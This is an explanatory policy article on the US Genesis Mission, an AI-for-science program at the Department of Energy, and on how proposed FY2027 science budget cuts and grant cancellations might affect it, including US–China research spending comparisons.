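# The Genesis Mission and Cuts to the US Science Budget

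## What the Genesis Mission is and how Congress funds science

The Genesis Mission is a United States government program to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it in November 2025. It has grown since, while the White House has asked Congress to spend less on science overall. Whether cuts undermine the program depends on what it uses from the rest of American science and on which cuts one means, because people use "cuts" to mean several different things.

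### The executive order

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct how they use the money and powers they already have, but only Congress can give them more money. On November 24, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In it, he compared the effort with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and told the Department of Energy (DOE) to build an AI system for research called the American Science and Security Platform. DOE oversees 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its Office of Science is the largest federal funder of the physical sciences.

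Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, provides general leadership for the mission and brings in other agencies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the work inside DOE, and he named Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, to direct the mission. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, noted that the mission resembles a plan DOE proposed in 2024 under President Biden, which also aimed to connect the laboratories' data and supercomputers.

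Trump listed six priority fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials (minerals and other substances that industry needs but may struggle to obtain), nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics. He also set deadlines, most of them for the energy secretary.

| Time from signing | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | Send Kratsios a list of at least 20 national challenges, which he then has 30 days to review and expand with other agencies |
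| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic, AI-directed experiments |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
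| One year, then yearly | November 24, 2026 | Report to the president on progress and results |

*Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) notes that the order commits no funding and that much of it applies only "subject to available appropriations", meaning only if Congress provides the money. Most of the early funding therefore came from DOE's regular yearly budget, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that works on science policy. The $293 million that DOE offered researchers in 2026 was for one call for proposals, which is only part of the program's cost. In July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies.

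A later president can also revoke an executive order. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil, the program's director, said that for the program to last, Congress needs to give more money to scientific research and pass a bipartisan law establishing the program. Two months earlier, the White House had proposed less science funding.

### The 26 challenges

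DOE published its list of 26 problems, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, on February 12, 2026. IFP sorted them roughly as follows.

| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Basic science | Physics from quarks to the cosmos; quantum algorithms; quantum computing, sensing and communication; materials with predictable functions; water supply forecasts; autonomous laboratories; particle accelerators; experiments at nuclear research facilities |
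| Lower costs | Construction and operation of buildings; nuclear power; fusion; underground oil, gas and heat; the electric grid; nuclear cleanup; paperwork and safety reviews at nuclear sites |
| National security | Response to nuclear threats; detection of weapons proliferation; tracing nuclear material to its source; links between weapons design and production; materials for nuclear deterrence; critical minerals |
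| Manufacturing | Biotechnology; advanced manufacturing; microelectronics |
| Data centers | New data center technology and its connection to the grid |
| Old records | Digitizing eight decades of nuclear research |

The list ranges from the nature of dark matter to building permits. IFP found that DOE had drawn most of the challenges from research already under way at its laboratories. The nuclear power challenge, for example, builds on Idaho National Laboratory's work with digital twins, which are computer models that track a real machine or process. Genesis therefore largely adds AI to research that DOE was already funding, so a cut to that research would also affect the program.

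IFP thought the list of 26 goals was too long. It noted that the Manhattan Project had only one, and said a shorter list would be easier to fund properly and to explain to Congress. It also understood why DOE might hesitate to shorten the list, since each laboratory has senators and representatives who want it to share in the work. Instead, by the summer of 2026 more agencies had joined and the list had grown to 33, with new entries in medicine and space, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026).

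### How the platform is meant to work

The challenge titled "Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality" is a fairly good example of the platform's design. Today, a team that wanted a better battery material would simulate candidates, make samples and measure them, with a good deal of trial and error at each stage. The Department of Energy wants researchers to use inverse design instead, in which they state the properties they need and work back to a material that has them.

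The work starts with preparing data. DOE's X-ray and neutron facilities have produced measurements of materials for decades. Before a model can learn from these, staff have to put them into a common format, digitize whatever exists only on paper, and record where each measurement came from and how it was made. A measurement is of little use without its temperature or units. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Gil told a House committee in December 2025 that this would have to go "discipline by discipline and field by field". In a July 2025 law, Congress had already provided $150 million for AI models for science, most of it for cleaning and preparing data.

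Supercomputers then train models on the cleaned data. Some are foundation models, which learn general patterns from a very large body of data, in this case how a material's composition and structure relate to its behavior. Researchers can adapt these models to many tasks. Others are surrogates, which approximate the results of a slow physics simulation in far less time. The laboratories are to share data, models and computing time through the Department of Energy's American Science Cloud.

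Gil looks for problems where a model keeps improving as it grows and learns from more data. He conceded that some fields lack the data and others need AI methods that do not yet exist, as Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. He also described a "massive" gap between the computing power researchers could use and what the laboratories have.

AI agents are programs that can plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. For the battery material, an agent might search the published literature, propose a few thousand compositions, use a surrogate to throw out those that would probably fall apart, and pass on a short list with a recipe for each.

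An automated laboratory makes and measures the candidates on that list. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California already has a robotic one, the A-Lab. In one of its Genesis projects, Berkeley Lab plans to have a team of specialized agents propose, test and refine ideas about materials there. The robots matter about as much as the software. If simulation takes a tenth of a project's time, even instant simulation shortens the project by only a tenth, so making and measuring the materials must speed up too.

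Researchers then retrain the models on the results, including the failures, because a recipe that yields the wrong compound helps to correct the prediction behind it. The agents choose the next batch using better information, and the cycle repeats in what DOE calls a closed loop.

The figures for how much time this would save are all hopes, not measurements. Berkeley Lab writes that its system could speed up scientific reasoning and discovery a hundredfold. In DOE's list, the path from discovery to market for the materials challenge as a whole shrinks from "many years to decades" to between months and a few years. The press release, *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), shortens this to "from decades to months", which is a bolder promise than the list makes.

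The loop also depends on X-ray and neutron facilities and the people who run them. DOE pays for both out of its ordinary research budget. If a facility runs for fewer hours, the models get fewer new measurements.

### The goal of doubling research productivity

The program's best-known goal, to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade", comes from a DOE press release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Meeting it would take steady growth of about 7 percent a year. In the executive order, issued the same day, Trump wrote only of multiplying the return on public research spending.

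Officials have since put it in other ways. In February 2026 Kratsios spoke of doubling "the pace of discovery", and in July the White House wrote of doubling America's "R&D output" (R&D is research and development). These sound alike but come apart when budgets fall. Research productivity is the scientific output obtained from a given amount of effort or money, so

output = productivity × resources.

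If productivity doubles while resources shrink by 20 percent, output rises by 60 percent (2 × 0.8 = 1.6), and DOE meets its goal as first stated. Doubling output on the same reduced budget would require productivity to reach 2.5 times its original level (2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5). A budget cut therefore does not by itself prevent DOE from meeting the original goal, but it could do so indirectly by taking away the data, instruments and people that the AI needs.

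It is also unclear how anyone would know whether the doubling had happened. According to Zhang, Gil gave no timeframe when a congressman asked for one in December 2025. He did say that success could be measured by computing capacity, the size and readiness of the datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. These would show whether DOE has built a good platform, but none of them measures scientific output per dollar. The yearly report to the president must cover publications and "measurable scientific advances", which are closer to such a measure, but the order does not require comparing them with cost. In *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (October 2026), DOE announced a new initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to advance the doubling goal.

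### From budget request to grant

The federal government's fiscal year (FY) starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year, so FY2027 began on October 1, 2026. Months before the fiscal year starts, the president sends Congress a budget request that proposes an amount for each agency, but Congress does not have to follow it.

Committees in the House and the Senate then write their own spending bills. The energy and water bill funds DOE. A different bill funds the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research at universities across most fields, so Congress can treat the two agencies quite differently in the same year. A subcommittee drafts each bill, and the full committee and then the whole chamber vote on it. At this stage the numbers are still proposals, and the two chambers often disagree. In the FY2027 round, IFP noted that the House committee left out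 money the White House had requested for a new AI and quantum office at DOE.

Once both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, the bill becomes an appropriation, the law that gives an agency money to spend. Amounts in that law are labeled "enacted" in budget tables. If Congress misses the October 1 deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level. The next deadline for FY2027 is December 11, 2026. Congress can also provide money outside the annual process, as it did in the July 2025 law that funded some of the first Genesis awards.

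In an appropriation, Congress sets totals for an agency's larger accounts, often with instructions about particular programs, and leaves many of the smaller choices to the agency. The agency then writes a spending plan dividing the money among its laboratories, facilities and grant programs. To award grants, it publishes a call for proposals, outside experts review the proposals, and officials select the winners.

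In July 2026 DOE announced the first 278 projects selected from its Genesis call, but the selected teams do not have grants yet. In a note at the foot of *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), DOE states that selection is not a commitment to provide funding and that it may cancel negotiations and rescind a selection "for any reason". A laboratory receives money only after it and DOE agree on terms, and DOE may pay it out over several years.

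### Four meanings of "budget cut"

At the House hearing in December 2025, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, warned that federal funding cuts would harm the Genesis Mission. According to Zhang, she cited the administration's proposal to cut the Office of Science's funding by 7 percent in FY2026, its termination of billions of dollars in grants, and the firing of scientists. The 7 percent cut was still a proposal, but researchers had already lost the grants.

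If a physics program received $100 million last year and the president requests $80 million for it this year, that is a proposed cut. Headlines may report a 20 percent loss, but the program has lost nothing so far, and Congress may well reject the cut.

If Congress then appropriates $90 million, that is an enacted cut, and the program by law has $10 million less to spend. Inflation complicates the comparison a little, because a program that gets $100 million two years in a row can buy less in the second year, even though no budget table will show a cut.

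In a reallocation, Congress would give the agency as much as before, but the agency would move $15 million from the physics program to AI projects. The physicists would be worse off than under the enacted cut, even though the agency's appropriation would look the same as last year's. Genesis could therefore cause cuts elsewhere in science, as well as face cuts itself. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the program (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Spending plans and award records are needed to settle that dispute, because the totals from Congress don't show where the money went.

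Finally, an agency can end a grant midway or withhold one that Congress has already funded. A 1974 law limits how far a president may hold back appropriated money, but an agency can also issue its awards late. A university group counting on part of the physics program's $100 million might therefore let its students go, even though Congress never cut the program's budget.

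## What Gil and the critics said, and the argument about China

Darío Gil made the case for the Genesis Mission in Washington on April 8, 2026, a few days after the White House sent Congress its FY2027 budget request. The request proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half. Gil talked mainly about China and speed, while his critics, then and since, have focused mainly on the request and on grants that DOE had already canceled.

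### Gil at CSIS

Gil was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The event page, *Can AI Accelerate Scientific Discovery?* (2026), describes an hour-long conversation with Navin Girishankar, head of CSIS's economic security and technology department. Their topics included supercomputers, quantum technology, research security and cooperation with allies.

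Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, reported that Gil credited Congress with "fantastic support" for the program and said the program would need more money to keep the United States ahead of China. Gil acknowledged that Congress, not the executive branch, would decide how much. In written testimony that the Department of Energy (2025) released for a House hearing in December, he had already thanked Congress for decades of bipartisan support, which he said had given the department the capabilities it needed for AI.

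An under secretary has to defend the president's budget in public, so asking Congress for more was probably as close as Gil could come to criticizing the request from the stage.

His most specific complaint was that the government does not have enough AI supercomputers. DOE hopes to reduce the shortage with new machines at the national laboratories. He also said that Genesis would train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI in their research, in addition to awarding grants.

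Gil justified the hurry by warning about China. "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time," he said. He spoke of "strategic surprise", a military term for a blow that a country neither expected nor prepared for, and of advances that would leave a country too far behind to recover. According to Zhang, Gil had told the committee at the December hearing that AI models were already speeding up some work by factors of 100 to 10,000 compared with traditional systems, and that an adversary who adopted them first would end up 1,000 times better, rather than 10 percent better.

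### The Tech Policy Press article

In an April 22 article in the online publication Tech Policy Press, Liu wrote that agencies leading the government's AI work faced significant budget cuts, which could undermine the goals of Genesis. The evidence in the article is narrower than her claim.

Most of it concerns NSF. By Liu's figures, the agency's appropriation stayed at about $8.8 billion in FY2025 and FY2026, and the White House requested $4.0 billion for FY2027. The proposed cut of $4.8 billion is about 16 times the $293 million that DOE was offering researchers through its Genesis call.

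The other evidence comes from Eric Yu, an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina, who said a lack of funding had led his computer science department to start limiting its recruitment of graduate researchers in 2024. Trump returned to office in January 2025, so neither the FY2027 request nor anything else this administration did can have started the limit, though later cuts may have made it worse.

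Neither piece of evidence shows that Genesis itself is losing money, since the program belongs to DOE. A cut at NSF would hurt Genesis only if the program depends on work that NSF pays for, and someone Liu interviewed argues that it does.

### Ramzanali on what NSF does

Asad Ramzanali was chief of staff of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden and now directs AI and technology policy at Vanderbilt University's Policy Accelerator. He welcomed the Genesis money and hoped it would spur innovation, but worried that it came alongside a proposal to cut NSF's budget by 55 percent.

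He starts from the claim that DOE and NSF play different roles, so more money for one cannot make up for less at the other. The figures on students support this fairly well. *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), a statistical survey that the law requires from the National Science Board every two years, reports that NSF was the main supporter of over 21,000 graduate students in 2024. Of the students supported mainly by federal agencies, NSF supported half of those in mathematics and computer science and 39 percent of those in the physical sciences and geosciences. Genesis needs people with this training. However, federal agencies together were the main supporters of only 14 percent of full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health, so most students would not lose their funding directly even if Congress accepted the whole request.

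Ramzanali also points out that NSF paid for decades of research that helped produce what people now call AI. NSF's own request, which would shrink the agency by more than half, also cites its "long and rich history" of supporting AI research.

Ramzanali's last premise is a forecast that future advances may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists who use AI in new ways, as well as from AI researchers. There is some precedent for major contributions from outside computer science. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network in the 1950s, was a psychologist, though the Navy funded that work, not NSF. If Ramzanali is right, a government that cuts most fields to protect AI could miss the next advance, because nobody knows which field it will come from.

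An NSF representative, replying for the administration, told Liu that the agency's work complements DOE's. The representative said that Genesis and the National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led program that gives researchers access to computing power and data, were both essential to American leadership in AI, and that the two agencies were coordinating on education and training. Gil had said something similar in December, when a congressman asked about duplication. He said other agencies had come to DOE wanting to build on its platform and avoid doing the same work twice.

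This answers a charge of waste, which Ramzanali had not made. The NSF representative seems to agree with his actual point. If two programs complement each other, shrinking one will usually make the other less useful, just as a new X-ray facility is less useful when there are fewer trained people to run experiments on it. Neither side estimated the size of this effect.

### Ross on canceled grants

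Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, had based her warning at the December hearing partly on grants that DOE had already terminated or frozen. She accepted that Genesis could meet its productivity goal, but MeriTalk quoted her as saying that the cuts had "created conflict" with the mission's ambitions.

Her argument is about trust. A university that joins a three-year project hires students and buys equipment relying on DOE's promise, and it may reasonably hesitate if the department has just broken similar promises. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarizes technology hearings, reports that Ross asked Gil how he would reassure universities that DOE would be a reliable partner. Gil called universities indispensable and said they would get research funding, time for their people at national laboratories, access to equipment, and new degrees combining science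 with computing. These are good reasons for a university to want to take part, but it still would not know whether DOE will cancel the award halfway through.

Other Democrats pressed Gil on the cancellations. He told Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon that he had played no part in the review that led to them and couldn't discuss the details. This was presumably true, but it left the department's reasons unexplained.

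Many of the canceled awards were for clean energy rather than the physics and materials research that Genesis mostly builds on, which weakens Ross's case. Ending a subsidy for a solar project doesn't take data away from an AI model of battery materials. The electric grid is an exception. It is one of the 26 Genesis challenges, and another Oregon Democrat, Andrea Salinas, pointed out that DOE had canceled money for a smart grid in her state.

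Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave a fuller defense in June 2026, in his first appearance before the House science committee. By then a court had ruled that DOE had unlawfully singled out grantees in Democratic-led states, and had restored seven of the more than 300 grants the department had canceled. Zhang (2026) reported in *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* that Wright denied politics had played any part. The motive matters to a university considering a Genesis proposal because good work can reduce the risk of losing a grant for poor results, but not the risk of losing one because of which party governs its state.

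At the same hearing, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, accused DOE of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research, meaning that it was moving money from that research to Genesis. Wright replied that Genesis takes nothing from the Office of Science's programs, because AI tools apply across all scientific fields. But the fact that every field can use the tools does not show that no program lost money to fund them. A biologist might find a DOE model very helpful and still have lost the grant that paid for her experiments. Wright came closer to conceding the point when another Democrat asked about the White House's proposal to cut biological and environmental research by more than half. He said the money was moving to "where it will make the most impact", and gave better hurricane tracking through Genesis as an example.

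### Girishankar on public research spending

Girishankar, who hosted Gil in April, is the most sympathetic of these critics. He and his colleague Chris Borges wrote CSIS's analysis *The Genesis Mission* after Trump signed the order, and they called the program well timed. But because the order brought no new money, they expected losers as well as winners. The losers would include research programs that gave up money to build the platform and scientists who lost time on supercomputers. They added that budget cuts and departures had already strained the staff at DOE and its laboratories.

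In June 2026 he raised a broader objection, telling Axios that the aim of stronger American leadership in science was hard to reconcile with a "four-decade-long reduction in public spend on R&D" unless the government reversed it. His argument assumes that leadership depends on public money and that this money has been shrinking since the 1980s.

The second premise is true of federal research funding as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), but not of the amount in constant dollars. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from NSF's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), shows federally funded research and development rising from $105 billion in 1986 to $148 billion in 2024 in constant 2017 dollars, an increase of about 41 percent. Funding reached low points in the 1990s and around 2016, but it did not decline over the four decades. The economy grew much faster,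 however, and NCSES figures show federally funded research falling from a peak of 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.63 percent in 2024.

Girishankar is therefore right if he means effort relative to the size of the country, which is probably the better measure for competing with a rival whose economy is also growing. But it is a poor measure of whether a given laboratory can pay its staff. The decline also began long before the Trump administration, so it is evidence of the country's habits but provides little evidence of the effect of this year's request.

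The first premise depends on what kind of research businesses fund. They now pay for about three-quarters of American R&D, but two-thirds of the national total is experimental development, meaning work on new products and processes. The federal government is still the largest funder of basic research, providing 40 percent of the money in 2024, compared with 34 percent from business. Companies now fund more basic research than people often assume, but not enough to replace the government.

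The administration's officials differ in emphasis on this point. Gil's appeal for more research money, in the same Axios article, is close to what Girishankar wanted. Asked in June how he would measure a doubling of productivity, Wright suggested getting the equivalent of $2 trillion of research a year while spending only $1 trillion, roughly what the country's public and private sectors together spend now. On Wright's account, the United States could pull ahead without spending more if AI raises productivity as much as he hopes.

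### Research spending in the United States and China

Gil cites China as a reason to move fast on Genesis, while Matt Hourihan, who handles government relations for the Association of American Universities, cites it as a reason to reject the cuts. In *It's Official*, Hourihan reports that China had passed the United States in total R&D spending, and he remarks that the news came in the same week the White House was due to propose spending less.

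The National Science Board puts China's total at $1.028 trillion in 2024 and the American total at $1.009 trillion. China's small lead depends on how yuan are converted to dollars. These figures use purchasing power parity, which is based on what money buys in each country, because a Chinese engineer's salary pays for more work than the exchange rate implies.

The comparison depends heavily on the conversion rate, as figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compiles statistics for a group of mostly rich countries, show. At the OECD's latest purchasing-power estimate of about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, China spent 102 percent as much on research as the United States in 2024. At 4 yuan, the rate from the 2020 benchmark, the figure falls to between 90 and 95 percent. At market exchange rates, it is about half. The OECD (2026) generally prefers purchasing-power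 rates for comparisons between countries, but it warns that they are designed for whole economies, not for research. Low local wages, for example, do not make an imported electron microscope cheaper.

The trend in China's R&D spending relative to America's is clearer than the level. Measured at exchange rates, which give the lowest figure for China, Chinese spending rose from 8 percent of American spending in 2004 to about 50 percent in 2024. Before adjusting for inflation, Chinese spending grew 8.9 percent in 2024 and American spending about 6 percent. China's total grew another 8.2 percent in 2025, to 3.93 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026).

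| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total R&D, 2024, by purchasing power | $1.009 trillion | $1.028 trillion |
| Total R&D as a share of GDP, 2024 | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Basic research, 2024 | $145 billion | 250 billion yuan (about $71 billion by purchasing power) |
| Government spending, 2025 | about $194 billion (federal R&D) | 1.32 trillion yuan (about $196 billion at the exchange rate, or $377 billion by purchasing power) |

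The United States is still well ahead in basic research. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025) is the source for the Chinese figure in the table. Even at 3.5 yuan to the dollar, a rate that favors China, Americans spent about twice as much. Chinese spending on basic research then grew by 13.3 percent in 2025, while the American total had grown by just under 5 percent in 2024. If both kept up those rates, China would match American spending about nine years after 2024, or in less than six years if American spending stopped growing. These are simple extrapolations, and growth of 13 percent a year rarely lasts. But they show why the request matters to the argument about China, since Washington pays for two-fifths of American basic research, the one large category in which the country has a wide lead.

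Government spending is harder to compare. China's figure of 1.32 trillion yuan covers more than R&D, and local governments spend two-thirds of it. The American figure covers only federal R&D, and the Defense Department accounts for about half of it. As a rough comparison, the two governments spend similar sums at the exchange rate, and China spends more when adjusted for purchasing power.

Government science spending in China and the US is also moving in different directions. Chinese government science spending rose 4.4 percent in 2025, and the central government's part rose nearly 7 percent. In preliminary data, Conor Gowder of SSTI, a nonprofit that follows research policy, found US federal R&D commitments for FY2025 almost unchanged, down $100 million out of $194 billion. The OECD reports that the US government's R&D budget fell much more in 2025, by 7.9 percent after inflation. The two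 figures can differ because the OECD counts what governments set aside in budgets, while Gowder counts what agencies have legally committed to spend.

A flat total can also hide a shift toward defense. NCSES (2026) reports that research inside Defense Department facilities grew 16 percent in FY2025, while research inside civilian federal facilities shrank 14 percent. These figures exclude most of DOE's national laboratories because contractors run them.

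China's R&D total is an imperfect argument about federal budgets because companies did 77 percent of the country's R&D in 2025 and accounted for most of its growth. Companies do a similar share of R&D in the United States. China caught up mainly because its firms spend more. A cut to NSF would not directly change what American firms spend, and a larger NSF budget would not by itself put the United States back in front.

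Spending is also only an input to research. Chinese authors wrote 31 percent of the world's science and engineering articles in 2024, and Americans wrote 12 percent. In 2022, 1.7 percent of American papers were among the most cited 1 percent in their field, compared with 1.3 percent of Chinese papers. Because China publishes more than twice as many papers, it probably still has more highly cited ones. Gil's premise that China is a close rival in science therefore holds up, whichever way spending is converted.

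His further claim, that a lead could become impossible to recover from, has much less support. The speedups of 100 to 10,000 times apply to single steps such as simulation, and a whole project speeds up by far less. Open science also spreads across borders quickly. Chinese researchers are the most frequent foreign coauthors of American papers, and either country can read what the other publishes. Gil's claim is stronger for secret weapons work, but even there the Manhattan Project, the administration's favorite comparison, gave the United States a lead of only four years before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

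### China's plans and Ding's view of the race

China's official plans give science and AI high priority. In March 2026, as the government presented its plans for the rest of the decade, the science minister, Yin Hejun, announced that basic research had passed 7 percent of China's R&D spending for the first time, according to Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026). Girishankar and Borges write that China is investing heavily in AI-driven research platforms, which would make it a direct competitor to Genesis. The amount is unclear because the statistics bureau's yearly communiqué does not separate AI for science from other research.

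China's main AI policy, AI+, has a wider aim. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that wants a sustained national commitment to Genesis, describes AI+ as a strategy for pushing AI through advanced manufacturing and into the physical economy. SCSP's *Escape Velocity* notes that China also set up a National Data Administration to organize and clean the state's data. Much of that work resembles the data preparation Gil wants in each field, but China does it for the whole economy.

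This fits the view of Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, better than Gil's. In a research memo that Liu cites, Ding argues that competition in AI depends less on reaching one breakthrough first than on spreading the technology over a long period. In his view, the country that gets AI into use across its research and production gains the decisive advantage, even if another country builds the best systems. Doing so depends on skills, infrastructure and ties between universities and industry.

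Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, reaches a related conclusion. In *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), he objects that the Manhattan Project's model of concentrating resources on a single breakthrough doesn't suit AI. A Chinese analyst may have reasons to play down an American program, but his argument can be judged separately from those reasons.

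Gil and Ding would spend a limited budget differently. If a permanent lead is possible, it makes sense to buy supercomputers and prepare data as fast as possible at the laboratories best able to use them. Someone who believed this could even defend moving money out of slower fields, as Wright did, as long as the program still had enough measurements and trained people. Gil's version of the China argument therefore supports more money for Genesis, but not necessarily for NSF.

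A deep cut to NSF looks much worse on Ding's view, because the agency trains students in every state and reaches universities that will never have a large AI laboratory. The National AI Research Resource would also deserve protection, because it helps ordinary researchers get computing time. Ding's argument does not defend every basic research grant, and it could equally justify spending on technical colleges or on help for small manufacturers that want to use AI. Parts of Genesis already fit the argument, in particular the plan to train tens of thousands of scientists and the sharing of models with universities.

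China's government is spreading AI through industry and paying for large research platforms while raising its science budget, so China's experience does not show whether Gil or Ding is right. The White House's request would expand one program while shrinking much of the research around it, which neither of their arguments clearly supports.

### The speakers' interests

Nearly everyone in this debate wants something from Congress. Hourihan's members receive federal research money, Ross belongs to the opposition, and Ramzanali worked for the previous president. Gil runs the program whose budget he wants to increase, and any program director would be expected to call for more funding. His call is somewhat more persuasive because he works for a president who had just proposed to spend less on science, so agreeing with his critics on that point was politically risky.

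Statements like that are good evidence of what officials will admit. So is NSF's description of its work as complementary to DOE's, because it doesn't help the White House explain why one of the two should shrink. Ross, Ramzanali and Girishankar all welcomed Genesis, which also deserves some weight because dismissing it would have been easier.

None of them could show that a cut had slowed a Genesis project. In April 2026, DOE was still taking applications and Congress was months from a decision, so there was little to observe. Ross could point to real cancellations, but her claim that they would harm the mission was a prediction, as was Gil's claim about China.

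George Whitesides, a California Democrat, said at a House hearing that NSF had awarded 55 percent fewer grants than by the same point in 2024, according to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. Anyone can check that figure against the agency's award records. FASEB also reports that the White House science office defended the pace by saying it had to make sure grants were properly aligned.

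## What the White House asked for in 2027

On April 3, 2026, the White House asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defense in FY2027, 42 percent more than the year before, and $660 billion for non-defense programs, 10 percent less. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) noted that the White House was again seeking steep cuts to research and education, after Congress had largely rejected or softened similar cuts for FY2026.

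The request for the Department of Energy (DOE) follows the same pattern. According to the department's summary tables, its total budget would rise 10 percent to $53.9 billion, because the agency within it that maintains the country's nuclear weapons would get 29 percent more. The Office of Science, which pays for much of the research that Genesis builds on, would get 13 percent less.

### The Office of Science, division by division

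DOE requested $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, down from $8.25 billion. The table uses figures from DOE's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, in millions of dollars. The last two columns split each division's change between construction and everything else.

| Division | FY2026 | FY2027 request | Change | Research and operations | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and environmental research | 854 | 396 | −54% | −57% | +84% |
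| Basic energy sciences | 2,528 | 2,146 | −15% | −13% | −38% |
| High energy physics | 1,235 | 1,120 | −9% | −17% | +10% |
| Nuclear physics | 866 | 791 | −9% | −17% | +29% |
| Fusion | 806 | 755 | −6% | +7% | −55% |
| Computing | 1,116 | 1,104 | −1% | −1% | none |
| Isotopes | 170 | 169 | −1% | +4% | −10% |
| Laboratory buildings, security, staff, training | 674 | 657 | −3% | about 0% | −15% |
| Total | 8,250 | 7,139 | −13% | −14% | −10% |

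Basic energy sciences covers chemistry and materials research and the X-ray and neutron facilities. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) puts the proposed cut at 20 percent, counting an extra $150 million the division received in FY2026.

About $1.0 billion of the $1.11 billion reduction would come from research and operations, and $110 million from construction. Construction spending would fall because DOE would spend $93 million less on an upgrade to the X-ray laser at SLAC in California and $93 million less on ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. Spending on all other construction would rise by about $77 million, with the largest increases for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York and a neutrino experiment based at Fermilab in Illinois.

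"Research and operations" still combines funding for scientists with the cost of running the facilities they use. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), a lobbying group of universities, scientific societies and companies, separated the two and counted a cut of $890 million, or 34 percent, to core research, but only $76 million to running the office's 28 large facilities. The coalition's members would lose money under the request, so they have a reason to make it look bad, but the two figures together come close to the $1.0 billion in DOE's own table.

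DOE would therefore keep most of its machines running but pay far fewer people to do research with them. The coalition estimates that DOE would support over 5,000 fewer researchers and reports that DOE expects 14,800 fewer facility users in FY2027.

Some of the deepest cuts are in fields that Genesis depends on. By the coalition's count, research in materials science and engineering would fall from $466 million to $293 million, though new materials are one of Genesis's main challenges. Applied mathematics would fall from $75 million to $59 million, and computer science from $85 million to $51 million. Gil had said that some fields need AI methods that do not exist yet, and these last two programs fund some of the people who might invent them. The computing division as a whole would barely shrink because DOE would spend more on quantum computing and on joint AI projects with other divisions.

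Two of the division heads also lead key parts of Genesis, according to Zhang. Hal Finkel is the acting head of the computing division, whose budget would stay nearly level. Bindu Nair runs basic energy sciences, which would lose several hundred million dollars.

Biological and environmental research would lose the most, both in dollars and as a share of its budget. Zhang reports that DOE would stop funding research on atmospheric systems, end most of its management of earth science data, and close the Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, whose instruments record clouds, sunlight and airborne particles. Earth system modeling would shrink by 76 percent, and the rest would focus on AI and taking part in Genesis.

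This is probably the request's clearest example of DOE keeping the AI while cutting the source of its data. Forecasting water supply is one of the Genesis challenges, and a model of rain or snowmelt has to be trained on and checked against fresh observations. Other agencies collect weather data too, but the White House also proposed cutting the largest of them, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, by 28 percent.

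Fusion is the only one of the six main science divisions whose research budget would grow. Most of the extra money would go to partnerships with companies and to work on how a reactor could produce its own fuel. The division's total budget would still fall because the White House wants to cut funding for ITER, an international reactor project it considers over budget, and spend the savings at home. ITER is not scheduled to begin full operations until 2039.

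### Three figures for last year's budget

People who agree on the $7.14 billion disagree about the size of the cut because they compare that amount with different figures for the previous budget.

| Starting figure | What it is | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| $8.24 billion | The FY2025 appropriation | $1.10 billion, 13.4% |
| $8.25 billion | The regular FY2026 appropriation | $1.11 billion, 13.5% |
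| $8.40 billion | FY2026 with a $150 million supplement | $1.26 billion, 15.0% |

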